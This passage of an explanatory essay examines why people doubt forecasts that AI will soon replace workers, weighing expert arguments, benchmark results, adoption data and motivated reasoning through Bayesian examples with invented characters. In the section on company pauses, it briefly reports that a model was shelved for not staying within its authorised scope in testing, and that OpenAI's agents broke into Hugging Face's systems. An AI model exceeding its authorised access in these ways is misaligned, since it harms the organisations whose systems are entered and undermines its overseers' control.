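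The forecasts that gave too early a date were mostly about machines doing whole jobs, while those that gave too late a date were mostly about test scores. Both kinds of mistake can happen at once, because a high score does not guarantee useful work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, warns that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming test may still be unable to build a working application. The record therefore gives Denise reason to doubt an executive who promises that AI will soon replace workers, but it does not give sceptics reason to expect AI's test scores to stop rising.

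### When companies pay for their claims

Actions that cost a company money might be better evidence of what its leaders believe than their statements. Sarma and colleagues describe investment in AI as an informed bet by people with something to lose. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

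A company that was only pretending to have powerful AI would lose sales by holding it back. Suppose Denise thinks a company would hold back its AI with probability 0.3 if human-replacing AI were near and 0.2 if it were not. Seeing a company do this would multiply her odds by 1.5 and raise her forecast from 20% to 27%, a larger change than the announcement produced.

She could also see the pauses as publicity, since a product that seems too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. In 2019 OpenAI attracted worldwide attention by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's free chatbots, and released it nine months later. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI another reason to look careful. If Denise thinks OpenAI would have acted the same way whether or not AI was close to replacing human workers, the ratio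 is 1 and her forecast should stay at 20%.

Even if OpenAI was sincere, its decision to shelve the release is better evidence that AI is dangerous than that it will soon replace workers. A system that exceeds its authority may be very capable, but few employers would want it to take over a job that requires following instructions.

Spending a lot of money on a forecast is good evidence that the spender believes it, but doesn't show that the forecast is correct. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its self-driving taxi company, before giving up on it in December 2024.

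### Declining to follow arguments

Someone who doesn't trust any of the speakers may struggle to judge their arguments instead, because a false argument can be very convincing to anyone who doesn't know the subject. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, described a friend who complained that he could not find employees willing to accept a conclusion just because a valid argument led to it. Alexander thought people who refused to do so were often sensible. He had found eccentric theories of ancient history convincing when he read them, and then found the rebuttals equally convincing.

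If false arguments on a subject seem as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument seems is no evidence of whether it is true, and a reader should keep the view she started with. Alexander calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness. It suits AI timelines fairly well, since the arguments are long and technical and nobody will know for years who was right.

The main objection is that the policy leads people to ignore true warnings as well as false ones. If AI were about to replace Martin, the invented translator, he might hear an argument he could not fault, decline to act on it, and learn that it was right only when his clients left. Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and many readers who followed his advice would have had to set its argument aside. He was not necessarily being inconsistent, because someone who works on a subject for months can check much more than someone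 who reads about it for an hour.

The policy also allows precautions. Suppose Martin thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cost him $20,000 of income over the next few years, and that a $500 course would prevent the loss. The course is worth $1,000 to him on average, which is more than its price, so he should take it even if no argument about AI has ever changed his forecast.

### When distrust is missing information

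Denise's objection is principled if she knows about the independent sources and still has reasons to doubt them. If she thinks only AI companies predict early dates, and learning about Lifland and colleagues would change her forecast, she lacks information.

Learning about independent sources could also make her more sceptical. The median expert on FRI's panel expects AGI around 2050 if it arrives this century. That is closer to the table's "not near" than to its "near", and hearing "not near" from the independent judge would lower her forecast from 20% to 11%. But experts have often underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, so she might reasonably give their "not near" less weight than the table does.

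She may also doubt that the independent sources are independent. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the company's progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but they disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their own report, with people directing and checking the work. Government would not be an obvious alternative judge for many Americans, who have little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

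These are reasons to give a source less weight, and Denise could say how much less. If she rejects every source, including those she would have accepted if they had predicted a later date, her distrust doesn't depend on how reliable the sources are and may instead signal which group she belongs to. To guard against this, she could name a source that would change her mind, and do so before she hears its forecast. If she chose FRI's superforecasters, for example, and their median then moved from 2047 to 2030, she would have to revise her own forecast or explain what she had since learned about them.

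## Objections drawn from the technology and the economy

Denise would have to reconsider if a source she trusted began to predict early dates, but many well-informed sceptics would not, because they object to the forecast itself. Some think current AI lacks an ability that most jobs need. Others think that firms will take decades to use what AI can do, that big changes usually come slowly, or that no machine can have a mind like a person's. AI's progress in 2026 weakened some of these arguments much more than others.

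### A missing ability

Most of today's AI systems run on large language models (LLMs), which begin their training by learning to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Several prominent researchers think this approach leaves something out. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most jobs require a certain ability, such as learning from experience or predicting what an action will do to the physical world.
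2. Current systems lack that ability.
3. More training of the same kind will not supply it.
4. Researchers will probably need many years to find a method that does.

If all four are true, human-replacing AI is many years away.

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI lacks a "world model". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. A waiter makes this kind of prediction when he sees that a tray will tip if he takes the glass nearest the edge. LeCun thinks an AI agent that cannot predict the results of its actions will choose them badly. In September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told students in Paris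 that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

LeCun concedes much to the other side. In July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said LLMs could pass the bar exam and write code but were "completely useless, essentially" with signals such as video or data from industrial sensors. In Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said they excelled at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is far harder to predict. As evidence, he noted that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

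LeCun supports the third premise by comparing quantities of data. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the biggest LLM has through text, and he concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. But a child's brain is also a product of evolution. Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth because evolution has already built the skill into its brain. LeCun counts four years of seeing but leaves out millions of years of evolution, so his comparison does not show how much data a machine would need, or what kind.

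Karpathy's own doubts, in that October 2025 interview, were about learning on the job. He thought of an AI agent as an employee or intern, and said companies did not yet hire such agents because "they just don't work." One reason was that a manager cannot tell an agent something once and expect it to remember. He compared what a model learned in training to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago, and the text of the current conversation to working memory, which is lost when the conversation ends. A bookkeeper with this limitation could do excellent work each day by rereading a client's whole file every morning, but would not build up knowledge of the client from one day to the next.

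Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to solve these problems. When Patel asked why not one year, or fifty, Karpathy said he had watched AI predictions succeed and fail for about 15 years, and the problems seemed difficult but solvable, so "it just feels like a decade to me." His estimate is an informed guess, but the fourth premise has little other support.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks fail when a problem differs too much from their training data. In September 2026, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

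Test results from 2026 have made some versions of the second premise hard to defend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* METR's 50% time horizon grew from about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to at least 16 hours for a preview of Mythos that METR evaluated in March 2026.

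The objection that AI can only repeat what it has read is now very weak, because a system with that limit would do badly on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. Marcus's version is also weaker, since ARC-AGI-3 tests how a system handles unfamiliar problems. The time horizons are evidence against the view that AI would always lose track of long tasks, at least in software.

Learning on the job is a more complicated case, because a player of ARC-AGI-3 learns new rules within a single game, whereas Karpathy was asking for an agent that improves over months. ARC Prize also ran Astra with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory, and the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. This suggests that better note-keeping may provide some of what Karpathy found missing, without a new kind of learning. The test doesn't show whether notes can replace ten years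 of knowing a client.

These results provide little evidence about LeCun's point on the physical world, because none of the tests involves handling objects. They also don't count against the view of Rafael, the invented engineer who thinks current training methods work only where success is easy to check, because a computer can check every answer on FrontierMath. METR's November finding that its staff had no use for the tests AI designed still supports his view.

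The blogger theahura (2026) replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that the burden of proof has moved to the doubters. They could once assume that AI could not do a task until someone showed that it could. Theahura thinks they should now have to explain why AI could not learn the task, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing almost any job and train the next model on the recordings. This might work well for data entry. It would be harder for Rafael's kind of work, because a recording of a manager rejecting a plan does not show whether she was right, and the company may not find out for three years.

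A sceptic has to be very sure of the last two premises to reach a low forecast. Suppose Rafael is 60% sure that current methods will never produce good judgement. If they can, he sees a 70% chance that AI will be able to do most jobs by 2035. If they cannot, he sees a 20% chance that someone will find a method that can. His forecast is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. To get down to 10%, he would have to be about 95% sure that current methods will fail and see only a 7% chance of a new one succeeding.

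LeCun's argument may also prove less about jobs than it seems. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that there was clearly a market for today's models but that they would "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. An employer choosing between a tax adviser and a machine only needs to know which prepares tax returns better. LeCun also has a financial interest in the matter, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars to build world models.

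### From tests to jobs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that jobs will change at the same speed. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The word "normal" is misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. Narayanan said "We're not AI skeptics" in his 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, and compared AI's likely importance to that of the industrial revolution.

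Their argument about work runs roughly like this:

1. Tests measure clearly defined tasks, while jobs also contain work that nobody has defined.
2. Before AI can replace workers, companies have to turn models into reliable products, and employers have to reorganise their work around those products.
3. People and institutions do this slowly, however fast the models improve.

Replacement should therefore come years or decades after AI passes the tests. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals start using the products, and organisations adapt. In their newsletter of the same name, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call the obstacles along the way, such as regulation, "speed limits".

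In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues were wary of the result because the prompt had "ended up being many thousands of lines" long, Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, and the agents could have found examples to copy, since students often write simple operating systems. Even so, the researchers counted the episode as further evidence that agents can work for a very long time without getting stuck.

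Unreliability is another reason why an AI system that scores well on tests may not replace a worker. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The economist Daron Acemoglu has dictated his letters since 1997 because of trouble with his hands, and according to Inc. Russia he still rereads every one, although his software is claimed to be 99% accurate. In a 200-word letter, 99% accuracy means two mistakes on average and only a 13% chance of none. At 99.9% the chance of a clean letter is 82%, and at 99.99% it is 98%. An improvement from 99% to 99.99% would hardly show on a chart of test scores, but it would let Acemoglu stop rereading. Employers may therefore see little benefit for years and then a great deal suddenly.

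#### What happened to software

Programming is the best place to look for these delays, because AI is most advanced there. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared what happened next. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

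| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers using AI wrote much more code but released only 30% more software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

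They think people are the bottleneck, since someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Suppose code and human review count equally, and both start at 1:

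output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code and review stays the same, output rises by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI doubles the reviewing as well, output doubles, and it can keep growing without limit as long as both increase together.

Demirer and colleagues could not see software that companies write for their own use, and could judge quality only from ratings and downloads. The developers themselves chose whether to adopt AI, so the matching may not have removed every difference between the groups. Still, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar gap with different methods. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised programmers' output by 3.6%.

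Narayanan expects other work to follow the same pattern. In a note about Anthropic's measurements of how much of its own research is led by AI, he recalled that a year earlier many people had expected software engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point and still need engineers. He predicts that AI will take over whatever work people can specify as a task, leaving them the "interstitial" work that is hard to specify but essential. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) similarly says that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

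This prediction depends partly on the argument about missing abilities. The human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured will remain unless AI learns to review code and decide what is worth releasing, which won't happen if Rafael is right about judgement.

#### Slow adoption, then fast?

Most American firms do not use AI. Census Bureau figures put the share that do at 18% and, eight months later, at 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Mint's *AI jobocalypse* cites a Census survey in which 20% of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI, compared with 37% of those with at least 250. Big firms employ far more people each, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably well above 22%. But a firm counts as using AI even if it does so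 for only one business function, which falls far short of replacing a worker.

The usual reply is that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, as it did with electricity. Power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David wrote in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that many factories at first only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

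Such a speed-up would probably bring widespread use of AI forward by at most about two years. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the odds that a firm uses AI grow by a constant factor in each period. When the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the odds rose from about 0.22 to 0.28. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI a little over three years later, and nine in ten after about nine years. If the share instead kept rising by half a percentage point a month, reaching those levels would take nearly five years and just over eleven. Someone who expects replacement by 2030 therefore needs a reason to think that AI will spread much faster than it has so far.

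In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School says that he and the consulting firm Accenture found that AI could already automate or assist with 41% of work tasks, but that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, partly because firms do not train their staff. He thinks this is temporary and that adoption will rise as cheaper, more specialised agents arrive. Large firms are now delaying decisions until they know what AI will cost, but Mint's writer expects competition to force them to decide sooner.

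A more radical reply is that the electricity comparison does not apply to AI that can do a whole job. Factory owners had to rebuild because an electric motor did not fit where the steam engine had been. An AI that reads email, joins meetings and asks when it is unsure would fit into a firm the way a new employee does, and firms hire new employees all the time. New firms could also start with almost no staff and take customers from older firms that never reorganised. This reply is convincing to the extent that such an AI exists, so it gives little support to forecasts about systems that can write code but cannot decide whether to release it.

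Today's calm job market may be weak evidence that AI won't replace many workers later. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on employment so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in five, ten or fifteen years. He expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades but thinks most of the people affected will find other work.

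Narayanan said in July that his argument holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Some people think this has begun. After Anthropic acknowledged in November that its progress might have doubled in speed, Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. In September, Naam had estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's effect on its own development would have to be five to ten times stronger for the process to sustain itself, though he added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. His estimate predates METR's report on Anthropic, so it may need revising. Even if AI's abilities did explode, the third premise would still hold for a while,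 because institutions such as hospitals would still make decisions through committees. Narayanan thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### How slowly the world usually changes

A sceptic can say something useful about AI without studying it at all. A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before, and it gives a forecaster somewhere to start:

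1. Technologies that changed most people's work have taken decades to do so.
2. AI is a technology of this kind.
3. A forecaster should therefore expect decades, unless there is strong evidence that AI is different.

According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu calculated that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the US economy. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, he expected firms to automate only a quarter of these tasks within ten years, or 5% of all work, and estimated that this would add about 1.5% to GDP. He calls the result a rough guess. He admits that models have improved faster than he expected but thinks the forecast is holding up, because few applications are both easy to adopt and able to change how firms produce things.

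The base rate supports only one of his two numbers, the quarter, which comes from history. The 20% is a judgement about what AI will be able to do, and recent progress calls it into question. If AI could automate 60% of work and firms took it up at the same rate, they would automate 15% of work in ten years, which is three times his forecast but still far less than most jobs.

People who expect fast change reject the second premise and compare AI with a different set of past events, or reference class. Some of FRI's concerned forecasters, for example, compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Others extrapolate from AI's own record. Richard Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people like him look at market indicators, while a critic of his pointed to measures of AI's abilities that have grown exponentially.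 Both sides have chosen real, carefully measured data.

Economic growth is perhaps the sceptics' best-known base rate. Karpathy told Patel that AGI would blend into the past two and a half centuries of roughly 2% growth, a period that includes steam power, electricity and computers. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* calls this claim indefensible, partly because it seems to deny the premise that AGI exists. The objection has some force, because none of those machines could do every job, including inventing the next machine, so growth over that period is weak evidence of what would happen with AGI. If the AGI in question can do only office work, the earlier machines are a much better guide.

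Even people who agree on a reference class can count its members differently. LeCun said at Brown that human-level AI was almost certainly harder than people think, because it always had been in 70 years of research. Laplace's rule of succession can put a number on this argument. After n failed attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next m is m ÷ (n + m + 1). If each year since 1956 counts as one failed attempt, n is 70 and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%.

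But AI progress depends on research effort rather than time. If the field does as much research in the next ten years as it did in the previous seventy, counting by effort gives a chance of 70 ÷ 141, or about 50%. Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) did this kind of calculation much more carefully, using several ways of counting, and reached about 8% for AGI by 2036. He deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be, so that readers could start from his number and adjust it for the evidence.

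To choose a reference class, one can ask what set the speed of past changes. Electrifying factories took decades because owners had to rebuild them, and a firm that wants to replace its claims department with AI faces a similar task. Researchers can raise a score on ARC-AGI-3 without reorganizing a business. AI's recent record is therefore a better guide to what AI will be able to do, while the history of electricity and computers is a better guide to when firms will use it instead of people. Vinsel (2026) makes the second comparison in *GenAI as Normal Technology *Adoption**, where he says people are taking up AI in the most normal way imaginable. His claim about adoption could be true even in a year when test scores rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

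### Minds and machines

Philosophers and scientists have also argued that computers cannot have human-level minds in principle. If so, no amount of progress will help. As an objection to human-replacing AI, the argument needs two premises and not just one:

1. Computers cannot have some feature of the human mind, such as understanding.
2. Nobody can do most jobs well without that feature.

Almost all the philosophical work supports the first premise. The second premise is about jobs, and most of these thinkers did not need to defend it.

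In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill is not a matter of following rules. An experienced driver senses that a car is about to pull out because he has a body and has spent years on the road. If Dreyfus was right, programmers cannot produce expertise by writing down rules, and the early AI programs that tried this did run into trouble. But LLMs learn from examples, not from rules written by programmers. Dreyfus also doubted that learning systems would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. This is an early version of LeCun's argument and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

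John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) describes a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to answer written Chinese questions as well as a native speaker would. Since the man still doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Philosophers still dispute this, and some reply that the whole room understands even if the man does not. Employers don't need to settle the dispute before deciding whether to replace workers with AI, because Searle assumes that the answers are good.

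In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can do something no computer can. He relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, which says that any consistent set of rules for proving things about numbers leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true. Critics answer that mathematicians would first have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and that they don't know this. Even if Penrose is right and AI will never have this kind of insight, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath without it, and few jobs require that much mathematics.

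Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) challenges forecasts about work more directly. They argue that human minds and societies are complex systems that no mathematical model can capture well enough for a machine to emulate them, and that machines will therefore never master human language or social interaction. If so, teaching, selling and managing would be safe from automation. But a machine can do a task well without modelling the person who does it. An LLM can pass the bar exam without a model of a lawyer's brain. LLMs have also made a lot of progress on the abilities that Landgrebe and Smith thought machines would never master, though passing an exam is easier than calming an angry client.

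These arguments could still affect jobs. If enough patients believe that a machine cannot understand them, they will pay for a human therapist, whether or not Searle was right. A hospital that wants Martin, the invented translator, to take responsibility for a consent form may also want someone who understands what responsibility is. These are predictions about customers and institutions, so a survey could test them better than a thought experiment.

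### Whose arguments are they?

Few people have read Searle or Acemoglu, but many have probably had similar thoughts. Pollsters have asked people to describe AI's risks in their own words, but seem hardly ever to have asked why they doubt that AI will replace workers by a given date. Their reasons have to be guessed from answers to other questions.

Most arguments against early dates imply only that human-level AI will come later, and even LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually. Of the arguments above, only the one about minds leads to "never", the answer most respondents to the Swedish survey gave. Perhaps many of them think machines lack something essential, although the strict wording of the question may also explain their answer. The American public's forecasts for FRI look more like the base-rate argument, since people expected slow progress after 2026, but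 a person can guess a distant date without having an argument for it.

Doubts based on slow adoption are easy to pick up from everyday life. The Business Standard column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* complains that AI is "over-promising and has under-arrived", and cites a PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. People who have never heard of Narayanan can reach much the same conclusion by looking around an office. Their observation is real, but it covers one office and is weak evidence about 2035.

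Other people repeat a slogan, perhaps most often "it only predicts the next word." Few Americans can have learned it by studying chatbots, since most of those in Mishra's data did not know that chatbots work this way. To conclude from the slogan that AI will not replace human workers, one must also assume that a system that predicts words cannot do most jobs.

That premise does not follow from the first. A model might, for example, have to predict what comes after "4,817 × 36 =". The text it learned from probably does not contain this sum, so the most dependable way to predict "173,412" is to multiply. Developers train the model to predict text, but it may have to develop other abilities to predict well. Karpathy, who doubted in the same interview that AGI was close, told Patel that predicting internet text gives a model knowledge and also makes it "intelligent".

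LeCun starts from the same fact but has a better second premise. He says next-word prediction works where sequences are predictable and fails with video and other signals from the physical world. Someone who repeats the slogan may be giving a short version of his argument without knowing it. If LeCun is right, that person is right too, even if they could not explain what a world model is. People constantly rely on borrowed arguments. Most patients who know that antibiotics do not cure colds because viruses cause colds could not explain why antibiotics do not work on viruses, but their argument is still sound.

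If she cannot judge the argument herself, however, she is relying on LeCun's judgment. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, take the prospect of human-level AI in the near future much more seriously. If she trusts all three equally, she should not change her view much in either direction.

Arguments borrowed from experts also go out of date. LeCun now says that LLMs are good at mathematics and programming. Someone who adopted his view in 2023 and still says "it can't even do maths" is defending a position LeCun has given up. She has no way of noticing this because she never knew which evidence the argument depended on, so what began as a principled objection is now a case of missing information.

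People can also accept a conclusion for reasons unrelated to the argument for it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes a surge of interest in their thesis after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. They found this strange, because their thesis is about how slowly firms and institutions adapt, and one weak product is hardly evidence for that. Readers who became sceptics because GPT-5 disappointed them would have had just as much reason to change their minds when GPT-6 Astra turned out to be good, although neither model changed how quickly institutions such as hospitals can reorganise.

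## Motives, identity and culture

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, also noticed how many people turned against AI after GPT-5 disappointed them. He wrote in VentureBeat in late 2025 that the public was in denial, the first stage of grief, because people feared losing their "cognitive supremacy". If he was right, new evidence about training methods or hospitals would change few doubters' minds, because their doubts did not come from such things.

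### The quarrel over "AI denialism"

Rosenberg offered evidence that AI was advancing, but none about anyone's motives. He pointed out that AI was far more capable than most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier, and cited a McKinsey finding that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI. These facts suggest that people who thought progress had stopped were wrong, but not that fear was the reason. Rosenberg himself finds superintelligence alarming and has warned about it for more than a decade, yet he does not deny that it is coming.

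The idea of stages of grief comes from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, who interviewed dying patients for *On Death and Dying* (1969). A patient who insists that the laboratory mixed up the samples is denying what doctors have already found, whereas someone who doubts that AI will replace most workers by 2030 is only rejecting a prediction, which most of FRI's experts also reject.

In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens says Rosenberg confuses denial, a reaction to something upsetting, with denialism, the rejection of established facts. By this standard, someone who says that AI systems never improve is a denialist, but someone who expects human-replacing AI in 2050 is not. Stevens also accuses Rosenberg of "poisoning the well", or turning readers against people whose arguments they haven't yet heard. Stevens has commitments of his own, as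 a fellow of a centre that promotes "human exceptionalism", the view that people are fundamentally different from animals and machines.

Other writers use the word too, including the political scientist Yascha Mounk. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *The AI Con*, objected to it in January 2026 in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender 2026). She says it makes critics look frightened, uninformed or given to wishful thinking, when they are fighting a project they reject. She mentions activists who oppose huge data centres, unions that resist having their members' work devalued, and artists who object to companies taking their work.

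Bender's reply defends opposition to AI better than it defends scepticism about timelines. A union organiser who expects AI to replace her members by 2030 has more reason to fight it than one who expects that in 2070. Rosenberg was complaining about people who said that progress had stalled, and resisting AI does not show that it has. Bender thinks that arguing about progress distracts from the harm AI is already doing. She may be right, but people deciding whether to retrain still need a forecast. She also says that AI's opponents are neither afraid nor under-informed, but she has no more data on their motives than Rosenberg does.

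Bender also rejects a request from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who wants more critics to try to make AI succeed at the hardest tasks. She does not see why she should test products for the companies that sell them. Her position is consistent with opposing AI, but it makes accurate forecasting harder. If critics refuse to run the hardest tests, most of the results will come from people who hope AI will pass them.

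### How people respond to a threat

The psychologist Ziva Kunda tested for motivated reasoning in "Motivated Inference" (1987). She asked students to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but there was no such difference among men. The men's results count against the explanation that heavy coffee drinkers were less convinced because they knew more about coffee.

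Nobody seems to have run a similar study of AI. It could ask working translators and recently retired ones to judge the same evidence that AI will soon replace translators. Both groups know the work, but only the working translators would lose their income. If they found the evidence weaker than the retired translators did, that would suggest motivated reasoning.

The closest evidence comes from ten studies that Jiaqian Wang of the National University of Singapore presented at the 2026 convention of the Association for Psychological Science. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) examined zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI, meaning beliefs that one side's gain is the other's loss. These beliefs made people feel that AI threatened human identity, and people defended themselves partly through "competence denial", or refusing to accept that AI is good at something. The effect was stronger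 when AI was superior to people and for tasks that humans and AI share. It was weaker for dangerous tasks, perhaps because few people mind if robots are better than they are at work such as clearing landmines.

Competence denial could lead people to forecast later dates, because someone who underrates today's AI will probably expect it to need more time. But Wang was explaining why people avoid AI, not when they expect it to replace workers, and the abstract gives no effect sizes. The effect on forecasts could be small. If wounded pride leads someone to think AI is two years behind where it is, their forecast might move from 2035 to 2037. A shift of that size would not explain why other people say "never".

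People can also dislike a technology without doubting that it will spread. A patient who would never let an AI examine her may still expect hospitals to use AI by 2030. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, ask whether people think they lose autonomy when machines gain it. Someone who believes this has as much reason to worry that such machines are coming soon as to avoid them.

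Not everyone avoids AI, either. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier research in *AI aversion or appreciation?* and found that people prefer humans in some studies and AI in others. They attribute the difference to whether people think AI is more capable than a human and whether they want personal treatment. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), almost as many people say AI makes them excited as say it makes them nervous, and many feel both. If motives shape forecasts, mixed feelings may push people both towards and away from expecting AI to replace workers soon.

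People who feel threatened can also change their idea of what makes humans special, without denying what machines can do. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues report three experiments with 920 participants. People who saw robots as having more agency, roughly the ability to plan and act, considered agency less important to being human. Many people responded similarly to chess computers, by deciding that chess had never required real intelligence. Someone who keeps redefining intelligence this way may say that AI will never be truly intelligent and still expect it to take her job.

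Threats to people's jobs often make them more worried, whereas denial should make them less so. Yam, Tang and colleagues found in *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* that robots made workers feel less secure. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that between 63% and 74% of Americans in every age group expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, who have most of their working lives ahead of them, the share had risen from 61% to 73% in two years. People who expect fewer jobs are not denying that AI threatens jobs, though they could still be in denial about how soon it will replace most workers.

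If the public doubted AI to protect human pride, it should be most sceptical about AI's most impressive intellectual feats. The evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares forecasts from the public and experts. The public expected lower scores than experts did on a difficult mathematics test, but gave AI a higher chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The public was also more likely than experts to expect AI to reduce jobs for doctors and teachers, even though these depend heavily on human contact.

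In FRI's 2026 survey, the more hopeful a group was about AI's effects, the sooner it expected AI to manage day-long software tasks. This pattern resembles wishful thinking, but the survey compared only three groups, which also differ in what they know about AI. Lifland and colleagues do not fit the pattern, since they forecast early dates but want a slowdown.

### Differences between countries

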